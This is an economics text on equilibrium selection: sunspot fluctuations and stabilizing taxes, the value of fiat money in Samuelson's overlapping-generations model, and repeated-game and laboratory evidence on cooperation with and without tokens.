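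Some paths without sunspots never settle down. Christiano and Harrison found that if households put a weight of 1.25 on leisure instead of 2, employment can follow a rule with no randomness and still look chaotic. Two such paths that started at 45.5 and 45.4 percent employment were completely out of step by the seventieth quarter. A ban on random signals would still permit these booms and slumps, and possibly some of the gain from bunching, although the paper does not calculate household welfare on these paths. The minimal-state rule is stricter because it also excludes paths on which employment depends on its own past only because of expectations.

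### A tax that stabilizes and a tax that also corrects

A government can remove the sunspot equilibria by changing the incentives that sustain them. Christiano and Harrison first considered an income tax whose rate depends on economy-wide employment $n$:

$$\tau(n) = 1 - \frac{0.31}{n}.$$

The tax rate is zero when employment is 31 percent. The government would tax income at about 23 percent if employment rose to 40 percent, and subsidize it at about 55 percent if employment fell to 20 percent. It returns the tax revenue to households as lump-sum payments and finances the subsidy with lump-sum taxes.

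The wage before tax is $\tfrac{2}{3}kn$, so the wage after tax is $\tfrac{2}{3}k \times 0.31$ at any level of employment. Work no longer pays better when everyone else works hard, so the belief that they will is no longer self-fulfilling. Constant employment becomes the only interior equilibrium (one in which employment stays away from 0 and 100 percent). The government never collects the tax in that equilibrium, because the threat of it is enough to keep employment constant.

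This tax protects households from regime switching but also deprives them of the gain from the volatile sunspot. Christiano and Harrison wrote that it also reduces welfare relative to the mild sunspot, but their standard errors do not really support that claim.

Their other tax aims at the efficient allocation, the plan that a benevolent planner would choose. Because output is proportional to capital and utility is logarithmic, the planner can choose employment and the growth rate of capital separately for each quarter. The problem is identical every quarter and does not depend on sunspots. The best plan is unique and does not fluctuate, despite the bunching effect.

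Under the efficient plan, people work 98 percent of the time and capital grows by 94 percent a quarter. These numbers are absurd for a real economy, but they show how far short the other equilibria fall. Discounted utility is about +10,400, compared with −363 for the volatile sunspot. The three simulations may have missed a better sunspot equilibrium, but no sunspot equilibrium can match the efficient plan. Sunspots help in this model only because people work and invest too little, and bunching recovers a small part of the loss.

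Households choose the efficient plan if a subsidy triples what they earn from work and capital, since the market pays them a third of what they contribute. A fixed subsidy of this size is not enough, however, because at least one other equilibrium survives. A test for determinacy would miss the problem, since no other equilibrium stays close to the efficient one. Christiano and Harrison therefore made this rate depend on employment too:

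$$\tau(n) = 1 - \frac{3 \times 0.98}{n}.$$

At 98 percent employment the rate is −2, which is the required subsidy, and the efficient plan is now the only interior equilibrium.

A policymaker who cared only about keeping output stable would have no reason to prefer either tax, since both eliminate fluctuations. *Optimal fiscal policy in sunspot-driven oligopolistic economies*, by Dos Santos Ferreira and Dufourt, reaches a similar conclusion for markets with a few large firms. In these markets, sunspots change what firms expect of their competitors, and a system of taxes and subsidies can coordinate firms on one equilibrium. The best system sets the number of firms to balance two effects of having more of them: mark-ups fall, but each firm produces at a less efficient scale. The paper attributes the welfare gain to this choice of equilibrium.

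### Sunspots as a way out of a poverty trap

An economy with increasing returns may get stuck when nobody can provide the right subsidy. Slobodyan's *Welfare Implications of Sunspot Fluctuations* studies a related model in which pessimism can lead to a poverty trap. For a given capital stock, if people start below a critical level of consumption, they work little and run down their capital until almost nothing is left. If they start above it, the economy converges to a prosperous steady state.

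Sunspots can push a trapped economy over this boundary. In the most favourable version of the model, they were worth as much as starting with 6.5 percent more consumption and no sunspots. This figure refers only to initial consumption, so it is not directly comparable with the permanent changes in the table above. The gain was large only near the boundary. Economies that started 10 to 20 percent below it seldom escaped, and on average sunspots made almost no difference to them. Slobodyan found no clear loss from the added risk and suggested that the bunching effect may offset it.

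The simulations somewhat favour sunspots by switching off the random shocks as soon as an economy escapes. More importantly for a fundamentals-only rule, the economy can take the path to prosperity without a sunspot. If people expected that path, they would start above the boundary and the economy would escape with certainty. Slobodyan assumed that the government lacks the credibility to persuade people to expect it. In an extension with taxes, the government can still make an escape through random shocks more likely by lowering tax rates or making them more progressive, which moves the boundary closer to the economy.

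### Markets that limit the chance of disaster

In Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov's model, trade in sunspot claims removes bad equilibria without any tax. Each person decides whether to invest, and investing pays more if others invest too. Either everybody invests or nobody does, and a sunspot determines which. Without financial markets, the disaster in which nobody invests can have any probability from 0 to 1.

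This example shows how trade restricts it. Half the people are poor and own 1 unit of goods, and the other half are rich and own 3. Utility is logarithmic, and investing is worth the effort only if it raises a person's consumption by at least 40 percent. Someone who invests gets 1.25 units if everybody invests, but only 0.25 if nobody else does. If everybody else invests, even a rich person gains 42 percent by investing, so everybody invests. If nobody else invests, even a poor person gains only 25 percent, so nobody invests.

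Now let people trade claims that depend on the sunspot. The poor fear the disaster more, so they buy insurance from the rich and pay for it when things go well. If the probability of disaster is $\pi$, each rich person receives $0.625\pi$ in good times. But 1.25 units are worth the effort only to someone who would otherwise have at most 3.125, so a payment of more than 0.125 destroys a rich person's reason to invest. Good times are then no longer an equilibrium. People can therefore expect a mixture of good times and disasters only if

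$$0.625\,\pi \le 0.125, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \pi \le 0.2.$$

Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov proved that, under a mild condition that holds in this example, a lower probability of disaster benefits both rich and poor, so removing the riskier equilibria raises welfare. Ordinary shares and bonds allow people to make the same trades as exotic assets would, but people must differ in wealth. If they were equally rich, they would have nothing to trade and the limit would disappear.

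When Jovanovic and Tsyrennikov chose numbers for a disaster that destroys 29 percent of output, the limit was about 2 percent, close to the economist Robert Barro's estimate of a 1.7 percent probability of disaster. The agreement is weak evidence, because the limit depends heavily on the cost of effort, which they acknowledged is hard to measure. In the example above, if investing had to raise consumption by 41 percent instead of 40, the limit would fall from 20 percent to 8.

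Trading the claims cannot remove the worst equilibrium, in which everyone is certain that nobody will invest, because without uncertainty there is nothing to insure. A rule against sunspots does not remove that equilibrium either, since it involves no random signal. The rule leaves the best outcome available, in which everyone is certain that everybody will invest, but people still have to come to expect it.

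## Money that has value because people expect it to

A banknote pays no interest, has no use of its own, and usually carries no promise that the issuer will exchange it for anything else. People accept it because they expect others to accept it later. By the definition behind the no-bubble rule, its entire value is a bubble, so applying the rule strictly leaves an economy without money. In 1958 the economist Paul Samuelson described a simple economy in which everyone would be worse off without money.

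### How worthless paper makes everyone better off

Hornstein and Krusell's *Money* presents a version of Samuelson's economy with logarithmic utility, and the following example adds specific numbers. A new generation of the same size is born each period and lives for two periods, and there is no last generation. Everyone receives 3 units of food when young and 1 when old, and food spoils between periods. Lifetime utility is the logarithm of consumption when young plus the logarithm of consumption when old.

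People would like to save for old age, but they cannot store food and have nobody to lend to. Today's old will be dead when the loan falls due, and the next generation is not yet born. So everyone consumes 3 when young and 1 when old, for a lifetime utility of $\ln 3 + \ln 1 = 1.099$.

Now suppose that the first old people own a fixed stock of worthless paper. If the young believe that the next generation will give them 1 unit of food for the paper, they are willing to give the old 1 unit for it today. Each young person then consumes 2 units when young and 2 when old, and lifetime utility rises to $2\ln 2 = 1.386$. The first old people also gain, because they consume 2 units instead of 1. The outcome with valued money therefore Pareto dominates the outcome without it.

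Paper money can have value here only because there is no last generation. If everyone knew when the world would end, the young of the final period would refuse the paper, so the generation before them would refuse it too, and so on back to the start. People must also want to save. If they received 1 unit when young and 3 when old, they would rather borrow, the paper could never have value, and the outcome without money would already be efficient.

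Money can have other values in the same economy. Let $m_t$ be the amount of food per young person that the whole stock of paper buys in period $t$. The young consume $3 - m_t$ and will consume $1 + m_{t+1}$ when old. Each unit of food they spend on paper brings back $m_{t+1}/m_t$ units, and they buy paper until a little more of it would cost them as much utility now as it adds later:

$$\frac{1}{3-m_t} = \frac{m_{t+1}}{m_t}\cdot\frac{1}{1+m_{t+1}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{t+1} = \frac{m_t}{3-2m_t}.$$

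Money keeps a constant value if $m$ is 0 or 1. For any other positive value, taking reciprocals gives

$$\frac{1}{m_{t+1}} - 1 = 3\left(\frac{1}{m_t} - 1\right).$$

If money starts at 0.5, for example, its value falls to 0.25, then 0.1, then 0.036. Food prices double in the first generation and nearly triple in each later one, although nobody has printed more money. If money starts above 1, say at 1.1, it has to be worth 1.375 in the next period and 5.5 in the one after, which is more food than the young have. There is therefore one equilibrium for every starting value from 0 to 1, and none above 1.

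| Value of money at the start | Consumption of the first old | Utility of the first young generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.139 | 1.107 | 1.100 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.302 | 1.216 | 1.139 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 1.386 |

This model also has the runaway inflations of Cagan's model, but here we can rank them by welfare. Hornstein and Krusell point out that every generation is better off when money starts at a higher value. Only the equilibrium in which the value of money stays at 1 is efficient, but even a hyperinflation is better for everyone than never having had money.

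Money can also be useful when people know it may fail. Suppose that in each generation there is a 10 percent chance that everyone stops accepting the paper for good, for no reason connected with fundamentals. As long as people still accept it, the paper is worth 0.895 and a young person's expected lifetime utility is 1.320. The generation that holds the paper when it fails ends up with only 0.744, less than it would have had without money, but everyone who buys the paper has good reason to take the risk. People would still give up some food for it if the chance of failure were 60 percent. The risk does lower the paper's value, and Dávila (2013) showed in *Implementing the Best Steady State with Savings in Unbacked Risky Assets* that in an economy with capital, markets also fail to reach even the best steady state that such risky money allows.

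### What each rule selects

The no-bubble rule keeps only the equilibrium in which the paper money is worthless. Every other equilibrium Pareto dominates this one. A forecaster bound by the rule would have to predict that the money will be worthless, and the prediction would come true if people believed it.

The minimal-state rule excludes the decaying paths, on which the value of money depends on its own past only because people expect it to. But it can't choose between the two constant values, 0 and 1, because neither needs an extra variable. McCallum's method for choosing between two solutions of a linear model is to shrink a coefficient until some variable drops out, and here there is no variable to drop.

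*The Role of Overlapping-Generations Models in Monetary Economics* (McCallum 1982) applied the minimal-state idea to a model of this kind. The paper concentrates on the solution in which money has a stable value and mentions in a footnote that an equilibrium with worthless money also exists. It describes the worthless-money path as bubble-free too. In 1999 McCallum noted that nobody had yet developed a general version of the criterion for nonlinear models. A linear approximation doesn't help, because it has to be made around one of the two constant values of money, and the criterion then selects whichever value the researcher started from.

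**The determinacy rule** keeps the better outcome, in which money has a constant value of 1. Paths that start just below 1 move away from it, and paths that start above 1 soon become impossible, so no other equilibrium stays close to 1. Every path that starts below 1 converges to 0, so the rule rejects worthless money and all the decaying paths. But the rule does not depend on efficiency, and in Christiano and Harrison's model of increasing returns it kept the far worse of two steady states. The decaying paths are still equilibria, and nobody on them makes a mistake or runs out of food, so the rule gives no reason to expect people to avoid them.

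There is a better reason if people learn from experience in the way McCallum suggested for Cagan's model. Today's value of money depends on what the young expect it to be worth tomorrow:

$$m_t = \frac{3m_{t+1}}{1+2m_{t+1}}.$$

If people expect a value of 0.1, the paper is worth 0.25 today. If they then raise their forecast to 0.25, they observe 0.5, and further revisions take them to 0.75, 0.9 and eventually 1. Any positive expectation therefore leads to the efficient outcome, and only an expectation of exactly zero keeps the paper worthless. This is encouraging, but it assumes that people revise their forecasts to match the value they last observed.

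The determinacy rule is also less reliable in other versions of the economy. Suppose people receive 4 units of food when young and nothing when old. With logarithmic utility they save exactly 2 units whatever return they expect, so money is worth either 2 for ever or 0 for ever. No path connects the two, so the rule keeps both. Hirano and Toda (2024), in *On Equilibrium Determinacy in Overlapping Generations Models with Money*, trace a general condition of this kind to José Scheinkman and show that it does not carry over to economies with capital. For any utility function, there are production functions that make the steady state with worthless money determinate and others that make it indeterminate. The steady state with valued money is determinate under fairly weak conditions. In one standard case, where firms can easily substitute capital for labour, the worthless-money steady state is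 indeterminate exactly when a steady state with valued money exists, and the rule then selects the one with valued money.

### Adding a small dividend

The no-bubble rule gives stranger results if the paper pays its owners a little food. If $d_{t+1}$ is the next payment per young person, the equation for the value of the paper becomes

$$m_{t+1} + d_{t+1} = \frac{m_t}{3-2m_t}.$$

The table compares four kinds of paper in the same economy.

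| What the paper pays | Possible values today | Which of them contain a bubble | Which are efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | All except 0 | Only 1 |
| 0.005 at first, then a quarter of the previous payment each time | 0.057 to 1.002 | All except the lowest | Only the highest |
| 0.005 at first, then half of the previous payment each time | 1.002 | This one | This one |
| 0.01 in every period | 1.005 | None | This one |

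When the payments halve each time, they add up to only 0.01, yet the paper must be worth 1.002. If its value became negligible, the young would be saving almost nothing, which they do only if they get back about a third of what they save. One unit of food in the next period would then be worth three units today. Because the payments halve each period while the value of each unit would triple, each payment would be worth 1.5 times as much today as the one before it. Their total discounted value would be infinite, and no price can equal that. The paper's value therefore cannot become negligible, and about 99 percent of it is a bubble.

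The land in Hirano and Toda's example must have a bubble for the same reason. Their general theorem applies if dividends grow faster than the interest rate in the economy without the asset, but more slowly than the economy itself:

$$R < G_d < G.$$

All three are growth factors per period, and in the example they are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If the payments instead shrink to a quarter of their size each period, $G_d$ is less than $R$. The discounted value of the payments is then finite even at the lowest return, so an equilibrium without a bubble exists again, and that equilibrium is the worst one.

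In the last row, the payments never shrink. The young earn a return of about 1 percent, and a payment of 0.01 forever is worth 1.005 at that return, so there is no bubble. People consume 1.995 when young and 2.015 when old, almost the same as the 2 and 2 they consume with worthless paper valued at 1. Yet the no-bubble rule allows this outcome and excludes the one with worthless paper.

Bosi, Le Van and Pham (2026), in *To Bubble or Not to Bubble*, prove general results about economies without capital. If endowments do not change over time, an equilibrium with a bubble exists exactly when the interest rate without the asset is below population growth and the sum of all dividends per person is finite. If there are several equilibria, every generation is better off in those where the asset starts with a higher value. Efficiency depends on whether the asset keeps absorbing a significant share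 of people's resources, which can happen with or without a bubble.

Replacing the no-bubble rule with a preference for bubbles would therefore be a mistake. In the first two rows of the table, almost all the equilibria with bubbles are inefficient. Bosi and colleagues also show that if endowments and preferences change over time, an equilibrium may be Pareto dominated even if its bubble never becomes negligible.

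### Money in an economy with capital

People in actual economies can save by investing in machines and buildings. Tirole (1985), in *Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations*, studied what happens to intrinsically worthless assets when people have this option. In the model, population grows at rate $n$, and the interest rate would settle at $\bar r$ without bubbles.

Suppose that the population growth rate $n$ is 2 percent per period and the return on capital $\bar r$ is 1 percent. A young person who invests 100 in capital gets back 101. If every young person in each period instead gave 100 to the old, each would receive 102 in old age, because the next generation is 2 percent larger. People are investing too much in capital, and an intrinsically worthless asset that absorbs some of their savings can make them all better off.

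Tirole distinguished three cases, in an economy that also contains assets such as land, whose total income stays constant:

- If $\bar r$ is greater than $n$, there is one equilibrium, and it has no bubble. A bubble has to grow at the rate of interest, so it would outgrow what the young can afford.
- If $\bar r$ is between 0 and $n$, there are equilibria with every initial bubble from zero up to some maximum. With the maximum bubble, the interest rate rises to $n$, and this is the only efficient equilibrium. In all the others, the bubble becomes negligible relative to the economy.
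- If $\bar r$ is below 0, the only equilibrium has a bubble. Without one, the discounted value of a constant income would be infinite.

The middle case is again Samuelson's economy, which has a range of equilibria, and only the highest is efficient. Tirole did not fully prove the efficiency claim, but Bosi and colleagues have since proved it for the version without capital.

The third case needs further conditions. *Comment on 'Asset Bubbles and Overlapping Generations'* (Pham and Toda, 2025) gives a counterexample in which the economy starts with very little capital. Wages are low, and people spend so much of their savings on the dividend-paying asset that they invest even less in capital. Wages then fall further, and capital per person shrinks towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit. The only equilibrium has no bubble. Pham and Toda compare this to Spain in the 16th and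 17th centuries, when silver from the Americas paid for imports and domestic manufacturing declined. They also prove that Tirole's conclusion holds if the economy starts with enough capital and dividends are small enough. Their correction does not affect the results about worthless assets such as money.

A bubble can do harm where capital is scarce because it draws savings away from investment. In Grossman and Yanagawa's (1993) model of a growing economy, a bubble slows growth and harms every generation born after the bubble appears. A no-bubble rule would protect those generations. Whether the rule makes people worse off therefore depends on whether the economy has too much capital or too little.

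Another objection is that money of Samuelson's kind may be a special case. *Rational Asset Pricing Bubbles* (1997) concludes that bubbles can exist only under relatively fragile conditions, including in some well-known models of money. One reason is that an asset whose income keeps pace with the economy removes the bubble, as the constant payment of 0.01 does in the table. But people consume nearly the same amounts after that payment removes the bubble, so this fragility is not evidence that the outcome was bad. Tirole added that bubbles can survive even if total income from such assets keeps pace with the economy, because much of it comes from things that nobody can sell yet. For example, the ancestors of a great painter who is not yet born cannot sell the paintings in advance.

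### Whether money's usefulness counts as fundamental

A defender of the no-bubble rule can reply that actual money is more useful than the paper money in Samuelson's model because it makes trade easier. A steelworker who wants bread does not have to find a baker who wants steel. Tirole defined the fundamental value of money as the discounted value of the transaction costs it saves, treating those savings as its dividends. Money that people hold to save these costs passes the no-bubble rule. Tirole also argued that if people expect money to remain useful for transactions, it cannot have a bubble on top of this value.

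McCallum made a related criticism of Samuelson's economy. A medium of exchange should let people consume more or have more leisure with the same resources, because it spares them the effort of barter. In the example above, people consume a total of 4 units of food each period, whether or not the paper has value. The paper shifts food from the young to the old, but it does not make trade easier.

This omission affects the model's predictions. In *The Overlapping-Generations Model of Fiat Money* (1978) and later work, Neil Wallace used Samuelson's framework as a general theory of money. In this theory, people abandon money as soon as another way of saving offers a higher return. McCallum calculated that money would become worthless if its stock grew by more than about 10 percent a year, but many countries have kept using their money through much higher inflation. Wallace and John Kareken replied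 that the prediction applies only if everyone is sure that the growth will continue forever.

McCallum proposed adding shopping time to the model. People who hold more money spend less time shopping, so they hold some even if it pays a poor return. Kareken and Wallace objected that this assumes which object serves as money, when a theory ought to explain it. McCallum accepted that the criticism had merit but thought it applied equally to most of economics, including the usual description of how firms turn capital and labour into output. He also pointed out that a model without a medium of exchange cannot explain which object becomes one.

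Hellwig (1993), in *The challenge of monetary theory*, gives a strong reason to think that ease of spending matters. Suppose a bond costs 100, pays 5 a year for ever, and is as easy to spend as cash. Its price cannot fall by more than 100, and after 21 years the interest adds up to 105, so the bond is certain to beat cash over that period. At some point, then, nobody would want to hold cash, and if people know this, cash cannot have value at all. Since people do hold cash alongside bonds, they must find cash easier to spend.

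The reply describes actual money better than Samuelson's model does, but it is a weaker defence of the no-bubble rule, because how useful money is depends on what people expect. A banknote saves people shopping time only if it can buy something. Tirole noted that money, unlike other assets, has a fundamental value that depends on its own future price, so it may have many fundamental values. *Revisiting speculative hyperinflations in monetary models* (Obstfeld and Rogoff, 2021) describes an economy in which people live for ever and benefit directly from the purchasing power they hold. Even with a constant money stock, this economy has equilibria in which prices rise ever faster until money is worthless. If money's services count as fundamental, the no-bubble rule no longer discards valued money, but it also no longer selects between stable money and hyperinflation.

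### A promise to redeem the paper

A government can remove the bad equilibria by promising to buy the paper at a fixed price at any time, and it may never have to buy any. Suppose the price would make the whole stock worth 0.05 units of food per young person. The path 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.036 is then impossible, because its fourth value is below the 0.05 that the government would pay.

The value of money cannot settle at 0.05 instead. Once its price stops falling, money buys at least as much food as people gave up to get it, so the young want to hold money worth at least 1 unit of food. That is at least 20 times what the whole stock is worth at the government's price, so they would bid the price up. Since no path can end at 0.05, all the decaying paths are ruled out.

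The promise also rules out the equilibrium in which money is worthless from the start. Obstfeld and Rogoff explain that a young person could buy money from the old for slightly more than the government offers, then sell it to the government a period later. The young person would get back slightly less food than they gave up, but would still gain because an extra unit is worth three times as much to someone who consumes 1 unit as to someone who consumes 3. That leaves only the efficient equilibrium, in which nobody ever uses the government's offer. In earlier work, Obstfeld and Rogoff had shown that even a small perceived chance that the government will redeem money at a small value is enough.

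The no-bubble rule would exclude the only equilibrium that the policy allows, even though policy is one of the fundamentals. What holders could collect from the government is worth at most 0.05, so at least 0.95 of the paper's value is still a bubble.

Cochrane objected that the promise would not prevent a hyperinflation, which could end with everyone selling their money to the government at the guaranteed price and the economy returning to barter. Obstfeld and Rogoff replied that the guarantee would still be there in the next period, so anyone who had kept a banknote could sell it for at least that price. In their model, money is useful to each holder regardless of how many other people hold it, so everyone would want to keep some. They accepted that Cochrane's ending is possible if money is useless to a person when nobody else uses it, but thought it unlikely in practice because sellers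 have no reason to refuse a banknote that the government will redeem, and governments can insist on their own money in payments to and from the public.

A more serious difficulty is that the promise must be credible. The government has to be able to raise the small amount of tax needed to redeem the money, and people have to believe that it would. Like many economic models, Obstfeld and Rogoff's assumes that the government can commit to its promises, and they acknowledge that there would be many more equilibria without this assumption.

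A guaranteed price also works less well in a growing economy. In Tirole's model, a bubble that is becoming negligible relative to the economy may still be growing in absolute terms, so its price would never fall to a fixed floor. Tirole instead considered a law that makes people hold a minimum share of their savings in one worthless asset, which the paper calls gold, so that the asset can never become negligible. With logarithmic utility, a very small requirement is enough to bring the economy close to the efficient path. Requiring a larger share than people would choose to hold on the efficient path does harm, because the interest rate on capital then stays above $n$ and gold always earns less than capital.

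### An interest-rate rule that also looks at savings

Modern central banks steer the economy mainly through interest rates, often with something close to a Taylor rule, which sets the rate according to inflation. Dognini (2026), in *Selection of Efficient Monetary Equilibria Through Aggregate Real Savings-Based Taylor Rule*, asks whether such a rule can lead an economy like Samuelson's to an efficient equilibrium. A rule based only on an inflation target can stabilize prices but generally leads to an inefficient equilibrium.

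The example shows how prices can stay constant while each generation saves less than the one before. On the decaying paths, the gross real return on savings approaches one third per generation. If a central bank kept prices constant, savers would receive this return only if the nominal interest rate were about minus 67 percent per generation, or minus 3.6 percent a year over 30 years.

Dognini's solution is to add a minimum savings share. Dognini considers economies in which the young save very little only when the return is low relative to the growth of their endowments. An equilibrium in these economies is inefficient exactly when total savings become negligible relative to the endowments of the young. In the example, the young save a third of their endowment in the efficient equilibrium and a share that falls towards zero in all the others. A Taylor rule that combines a ceiling on inflation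 with a minimum savings share therefore leads to an efficient equilibrium, if the ceiling is not too low and the minimum is not too high.

Such a central bank would need to measure savings and know roughly what share is achievable, but it would not need to know whether the value of money is a bubble. The result also covers only equilibria that are stable under the bank's rule. Cochrane argues that economics does not rule out explosive inflation, which is a reason to doubt that an economy must end up in a stable one.

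## Trust and cooperation that rest on past behaviour

People may do favours, just as they accept banknotes, because of what they expect others to do later. Someone helps a neighbour today because they expect help in return, and stops helping neighbours who let them down. Past behaviour then affects what people do now, even if it no longer affects anyone's payoffs.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two people each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each person gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so if they play only once, both defect and get 1 each.

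Suppose instead that they play round after round with no fixed end, and that each puts a weight of $\delta$, the discount factor, on the next round relative to the current one. Both cooperate until someone defects, and from then on both defect for ever. Cooperation is an equilibrium if it is worth at least as much as defecting once and getting 1 in every later round:

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta \ge 0.5.$$

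With $\delta = 0.8$, for example, cooperating is worth 15 in total and defecting is worth 9. The threat to retaliate is credible because someone who expects the other person to defect does best by defecting too.

Cooperation gives each person a payoff of 3 a round and Pareto dominates permanent defection, which is also an equilibrium. A past defection doesn't change the choices or payoffs the two people have ahead of them, so they react to it only because each expects the other to react.

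### A fundamentals-only rule for games

Game theorists often exclude this kind of behaviour. In *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*, Maskin and Tirole (2001) let strategies depend only on the part of history relevant to payoffs. Roughly, two histories count as the same if every player has the same options after both and ranks those options the same way, provided the other players also treat the two histories alike. An equilibrium is Markov perfect if everyone uses such strategies and nobody would gain by deviating at any point in the game.

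In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game ahead is the same after every history, so a Markov strategy cannot respond to what the other player did. Defecting today then has no effect on how the other player behaves tomorrow, so both players defect. However patient they are, the only Markov perfect equilibrium gives each of them 1 a round, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

Maskin and Tirole argued that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality. These strategies involve no "bootstrapping", in which people respond to a variable only because others do. McCallum used the same word for the influences that the minimal-state rule removes. A model with fewer equilibria and variables is also easier to test. But Maskin and Tirole considered bootstrap behaviour equally worthy of study, and they did not propose forbidding people from engaging in it.

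The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected that such strategies make people's beliefs strangely passive. If two people are bargaining over a sum of money and one has a strategy of always demanding half, the other must still expect a demand for half even after 17 demands in a row for 60 percent. Maskin and Tirole replied that Rubinstein was describing people who are unsure of each other's preferences, and that the version of their concept for such games lets people learn from behaviour. The rule therefore excludes only reactions to past behaviour that reveals nothing relevant to payoffs. It can allow a lender to refuse someone with unpaid debts, because the lender may have learned from the debts that the person is unreliable, which is relevant to the lender's payoff.

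The Markov rule treats variables that barely matter in a way that resembles McCallum's method of shrinking a coefficient to zero. If each past defection in a repeated game changed later payoffs by a thousandth, strategies could formally depend on it, and players could retaliate again. Maskin and Tirole would then keep only equilibria close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original game, and they proved that such equilibria generally exist.

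However, McCallum designed the minimal-state rule to select a single solution, while the Markov rule can leave several. Suppose two people get 3 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing A and always choosing B are both Markov perfect.

The more important difference is that reactions to the past give people a reason to behave well in a repeated game, but not in Cagan's model. No single person in Cagan's model can move the price level, so letting past prices matter does not improve anyone's incentives. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects loses 2 in every later round, and this loss makes cooperation possible. Removing the reaction to history therefore removes the better equilibrium.

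### Money as a record of past behaviour

Retaliation requires people to know how others have behaved, and strangers usually lack this knowledge. In *Money is memory*, Kocherlakota argued that money partly makes up for this. The paper compares economies that have money with economies that have memory, meaning that people know the full history of everyone they have dealt with, directly or indirectly. Its main result is that people can achieve with memory any allocation they can achieve with money. In the overlapping-generations economy, for example, the young could give food only to old people known to have given food when they were young. *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, a less technical version of the argument, also applies it to models of trade between strangers.

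Dentler (2026), in *Money Is Memory*, shows that a full record of past behaviour can achieve more than money in a model where people search for trading partners. Someone who always helps others but happens to need help several times in a row may run out of money, but a full record would show that this person still deserves help.

The Markov rule and the no-bubble rule therefore exclude different ways of trading. Markov strategies may depend on token holdings, because only someone with a token can offer it in exchange for help. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020), in *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, point out that trading help for tokens is a Markov strategy, while giving help under a social norm depends on history. The Markov rule allows trade with intrinsically worthless tokens but forbids an exchange of gifts that relies on retaliation. The no-bubble rule forbids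 such tokens from having value but does not apply to gifts, which have no asset price. Strangers bound by both rules could not cooperate in either way.

### Helping strangers with and without tokens

Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, tested whether people reach the cooperative equilibrium. They divided 448 students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In each round, group members met in anonymous pairs, and one person in each pair could help the other. Helping reduced the helper's payoff from 8 to 2 and raised the other person's from 8 to 20. The roles changed at random, and everyone learned what fraction of the group had helped.

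Full cooperation was an equilibrium in every group. Helping cost 6, while continued cooperation was worth an average of 3 per person per round, or about 40 in future gains given a 93 percent chance of another round.

In half of the sessions, participants also had worthless tokens, which they could offer in return for help. They could still help for free. The table shows how often people helped, according to Bigoni and colleagues.

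| Group size | Without tokens | With tokens, when the person needing help had one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70.7% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 34.2% | 47.9% |
| 32 | 28.5% | 51.7% |

Without tokens, people cooperated less in larger groups, even though the payoffs and the quality of information were the same. With tokens, group size made no significant difference.

The last column overstates cooperation with tokens because it leaves out meetings in which the person needing help had no token. These made up 39.5 percent of meetings in groups of four. Across the experiment, people helped in only 13.9 percent of such meetings. If that rate also held in groups of four, people helped in about 38 percent of all meetings when tokens were available, compared with 49 percent when they were not. In groups of 32, tokens would still have raised overall cooperation unless the person needing help had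 no token in more than about 61 percent of meetings.

A later experiment, which Bigoni and colleagues also describe, avoided most of this problem by having people in groups of eight take turns giving and receiving help, so that nobody who needed help would ever lack a token if everyone traded. In the last of five games, people helped in 71.9 percent of all meetings with tokens and 47.1 percent without.

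Tokens worked better in large groups partly because they do not require everyone to follow the same convention. Two people can trade help for a token whatever the rest of the group does, and someone who refuses to help only misses out on a token. If the whole group instead retaliates forever after any defection, one defector ends cooperation for everybody.

Habit alone does not explain why the participants traded tokens, even though they use money in daily life. To test this, the researchers gave everyone five tokens at the start, enough to buy help for ten rounds. People could expect the game to continue for only about three more rounds, so they had little reason to earn another token. By the last game, they traded in 13.7 percent of the meetings where they could have, compared with 74.0 percent when tokens were scarce.

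In the groups with tokens, people helped in only 14.6 percent of meetings, far less than in the groups without them. The norm of helping for free was still an equilibrium, since it needed a continuation probability of at least 0.375 and the actual one was 0.75. Having this useless form of money made it harder for people to reach that equilibrium.

Records of behaviour have supported less cooperation in experiments than Kocherlakota's result might suggest. In another experiment that Bigoni and colleagues review, people in groups of four could pay to see a stranger's record in one version and to publish a stranger's conduct in the other. They cooperated 37.5 percent of the time in the first version and 49.4 percent in the second, compared with 48.2 percent without records. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2018), in *Money is more than memory*, compared money directly with a public record and found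 that the two are not equivalent in practice. Kocherlakota's result shows which outcomes a record makes possible, but people may still fail to coordinate on them.

### When gifts could do better than money

Duffy and Puzzello (2014), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, studied a case in which the best gift equilibrium is better than the monetary one. In each period, members of groups of 6 or 14 met in random pairs, and a coin toss made one the producer and the other the consumer. The consumer asked for a quantity $q$, with or without offering tokens, and the producer accepted or refused. Producing $q$ cost $q$ points and consuming it was worth $7\ln(1+q)$ points, so the total gain is greatest at $q = 6$.

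Each person started with 8 tokens, and after each round of meetings everyone could buy and sell tokens in a market. The game continued with probability 5/6. A producer who accepts tokens has to wait to spend them, and the game may end first, so in the monetary equilibrium people trade only 4 units, which still yields 95 percent of the greatest possible gain. People could also have exchanged gifts of 6 units, backed by retaliation, because the continuation probability was high enough in both group sizes.

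Duffy and Puzzello ran eight sessions with tokens and nine without. The table shows averages over the sessions.

| | Offers accepted | Quantity per accepted offer | Share of the greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best gift equilibrium (theory) | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| Monetary equilibrium (theory) | 100% | 4 | 95% |
| Groups of 6 with tokens | 51% | 4.16 | 43% |
| Groups of 14 with tokens | 41% | 3.51 | 31% |
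| Groups of 6 without tokens | 50% | 1.24 | 27% |
| Groups of 14 without tokens | 40% | 1.22 | 21% |

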